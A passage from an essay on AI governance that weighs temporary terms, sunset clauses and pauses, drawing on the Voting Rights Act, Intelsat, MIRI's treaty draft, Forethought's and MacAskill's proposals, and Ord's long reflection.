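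Even a thorough review can leave the weakest part of a law unchanged. In 1965 the Voting Rights Act required some states and counties with a history of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress set this requirement to last five years, then renewed it for 5, 7, 25 and 25 years. For the last renewal, in 2006, it compiled thousands of pages of evidence but kept a 1975 formula for deciding which places needed approval. Changing the formula could have split the bill's supporters. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula as out of date, which in practice ended a requirement that many people thought was still needed.

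These cases don't give a figure for *f*, and all are American laws, which a single legislature could change. But they suggest that an end date works better when somebody with the staff and access to find problems reports before the vote. The evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside AI companies could do this for AI rules. In MIRI's draft, officials of the new treaty body would test AI models and advise on whether to change the limits, although people who run a treaty have some reason to conclude that it is working.

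More reviewers help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of missing a bad rule. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 25 per cent of the time, which is worth an extra 4.5 in the example. If both rely on the same AI model and miss the same things, the second reviewer adds nothing.

The right to leave can also help expose a bad rule, because one country's departure shows the others what happens without the rule, as Britain's did when it left the gold standard. MIRI deliberately gives up this benefit in its draft, since a country that left and built superintelligence would endanger everyone. On less dangerous subjects, countries could agree not to penalise any that leave a treaty, or let a few volunteers follow other rules while independent researchers compare the results.

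Amodei wants the federal law to set mainly minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees. As with the Basel rules for banks, this would let states test stricter rules but not looser ones.

### Temporary terms for powerful institutions

Intelsat began under temporary terms and later renegotiated them. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries set it up in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Nobody yet knew how the system would work or what it would earn, so the members signed an interim agreement. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the American company Comsat, which also managed the system, began with 61 per cent.

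Negotiations for permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped any one member's share of the votes on the governing board at 40 per cent and arranged for Comsat to hand over management to Intelsat's own staff. The interim terms had let the system start quickly without making American control permanent.

Intelsat also shows a risk of temporary terms. The interim agreement stayed in force until members had a new one, so the United States kept its advantage while the talks dragged on. The United States still had a reason to compromise, because a worldwide network needed other countries' ground stations and customers. If the stronger party can manage without the others, it may have no reason to finish the talks.

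This weakness matters for a plan from Forethought, which mentions Intelsat as a precedent. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether the first project to build AGI could gain enough of an advantage to become a world government in practice. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other power without bloodshed. Forethought therefore prefers that a coalition of democratic governments run the project under explicitly temporary terms, with a binding promise to renegotiate them after a set number of years. By then, people would have had more time to think about how to govern such a world, and better AI to help them.

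The case for temporary terms is strong, but if the project succeeds and can disarm every army, it can also ignore its promise to renegotiate. Several governments sharing control could restrain one another, which is one reason Forethought wants a coalition, but that would protect members better than outsiders. Forethought wants to give outsiders major benefits and credible assurances that their sovereignty is safe, but says little about how to make the assurances credible.

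The voting system is also hard to keep temporary. Forethought wants each country to have a fixed share of the votes, so that no country can gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But if populations change greatly for other reasons, the fixed shares will become less fair, and the countries that benefit from them will have to agree to any change.

### One month at a time

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes an even shorter first agreement. The United States would promise to pause work on the most advanced AI for one month once AI begins to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts would decide when that point had come, using agreed benchmarks as a guide. Other countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and the protection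 of democracy.

He thinks a month-long pause is politically realistic because the United States would probably be more than a month ahead, and pausing would give its rivals less reason to steal its models or attack. The delegates would also know much more than people do now and have better AI advice. But he concedes that if progress is very fast, the explosion might be well under way before the convention could meet, and that the United States might later be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. A reader of the note worried that the panel might declare an explosion that wasn't happening, or that everyone might wait for one that never came and neglect the dangers of gradual progress.

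The convention would also create the conditions for a premature consensus. Delegates would use AI to settle many of the world's hardest questions in 30 days, with the United States probably making the final decisions. MacAskill wants to negotiate the subjects together so that the treaties don't conflict. But if countries trade concessions across subjects, a government that later wants to correct the treaty on digital beings may have to reopen the one on space.

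In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the convention could make its first results temporary, adopting a constitution for one year and then renegotiating it. Viatopia is his name for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. At first, the delegates would need only enough wisdom to see that they need more time. After a month they might pause for another month, then for several, and eventually take as long as the questions require. This is a beneficial form of lock-in escape velocity, in which each short period of reflection makes the next one possible.

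One reader, Jacob Watts, objected that a series of agreements with increasingly long terms is itself gradual lock-in. Longer terms mean fewer renewals. Over 63 years, an agreement with one-year terms comes up for renewal 62 times. If the terms start at one year and double each time, it comes up only five times, and the fifth renewal starts a 32-year term. The Voting Rights Act went from five-year terms to 25-year terms without anyone planning it.

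Watts also pointed out that the comparison with escape velocity is weaker than it looks. Leaders who want to keep power have the same aim in every period and gain more power to achieve it, whereas people who are reflecting may change their minds about whether to continue. That possibility makes permanent reflection less likely, but it also means a temporary constitution could become permanent because the people who wrote it grew confident in it.

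Governments could reduce the risk by keeping the agreement's term short, even when it seems to be working, and by making renewal depend partly on the countries that did worst under it. This would create uncertainty, since few companies would build a fish-processing plant if the rules might change next year. A more practical arrangement might fix technical rules for longer periods but grant powers to whoever is in charge only for short ones.

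A one-month pause also poses a political difficulty. Another reader noted that people who want faster progress may fear it would lead to a permanent one. MacAskill openly hopes that a short pause might become a long one, which gives them a good reason to oppose even the first month.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious form of waiting is the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord makes it the second of three stages for humanity, between reaching safety and working to achieve the best future. Most people would go on with ordinary life during the reflection, avoiding only actions that would permanently close off major possibilities.

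Ord thinks humanity can take its time, because he estimates that the universe's expansion puts only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year. At that rate, humanity would lose access to 0.02 per cent of it during a million years of reflection, so *L* in the example is tiny. *L* looks much larger to people alive now if the reflection also delays cures and economic growth, as Goldstein and Salib fear. So people may disagree about the long reflection mainly because they differ on how much weight to give the interests of the living against those of a vast future population.

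Reflection is also limited if nobody tries anything in the meantime. Philosophers might find contradictions in a moral theory by thinking about it, but they probably couldn't learn what a new kind of society is like to live in. MacAskill partly avoids this problem in *What We Owe the Future*, where he wants a world with many different societies that people can compare and move between. That world would still have to forbid irreversible experiments, which may be the ones people disagree about most.

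Hanson objects that a body enforcing the wait could itself lock in values, and this problem is hard to avoid. If one group is allowed to settle distant stars while the others are still thinking, those stars will be taken by the time the others decide. But a body able to stop every such group would also decide which actions counted as irreversible, and it could use that power to forbid changes it disliked.

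Supporters can reply that the ban would only need to cover a few actions, such as sending out spacecraft that build copies of themselves. That would leave far more freedom than a government that controlled everything. But a single launch could defeat the ban, so inspectors would have to watch every country and company able to build such a craft. As the technology got cheaper, they would have to watch more people.
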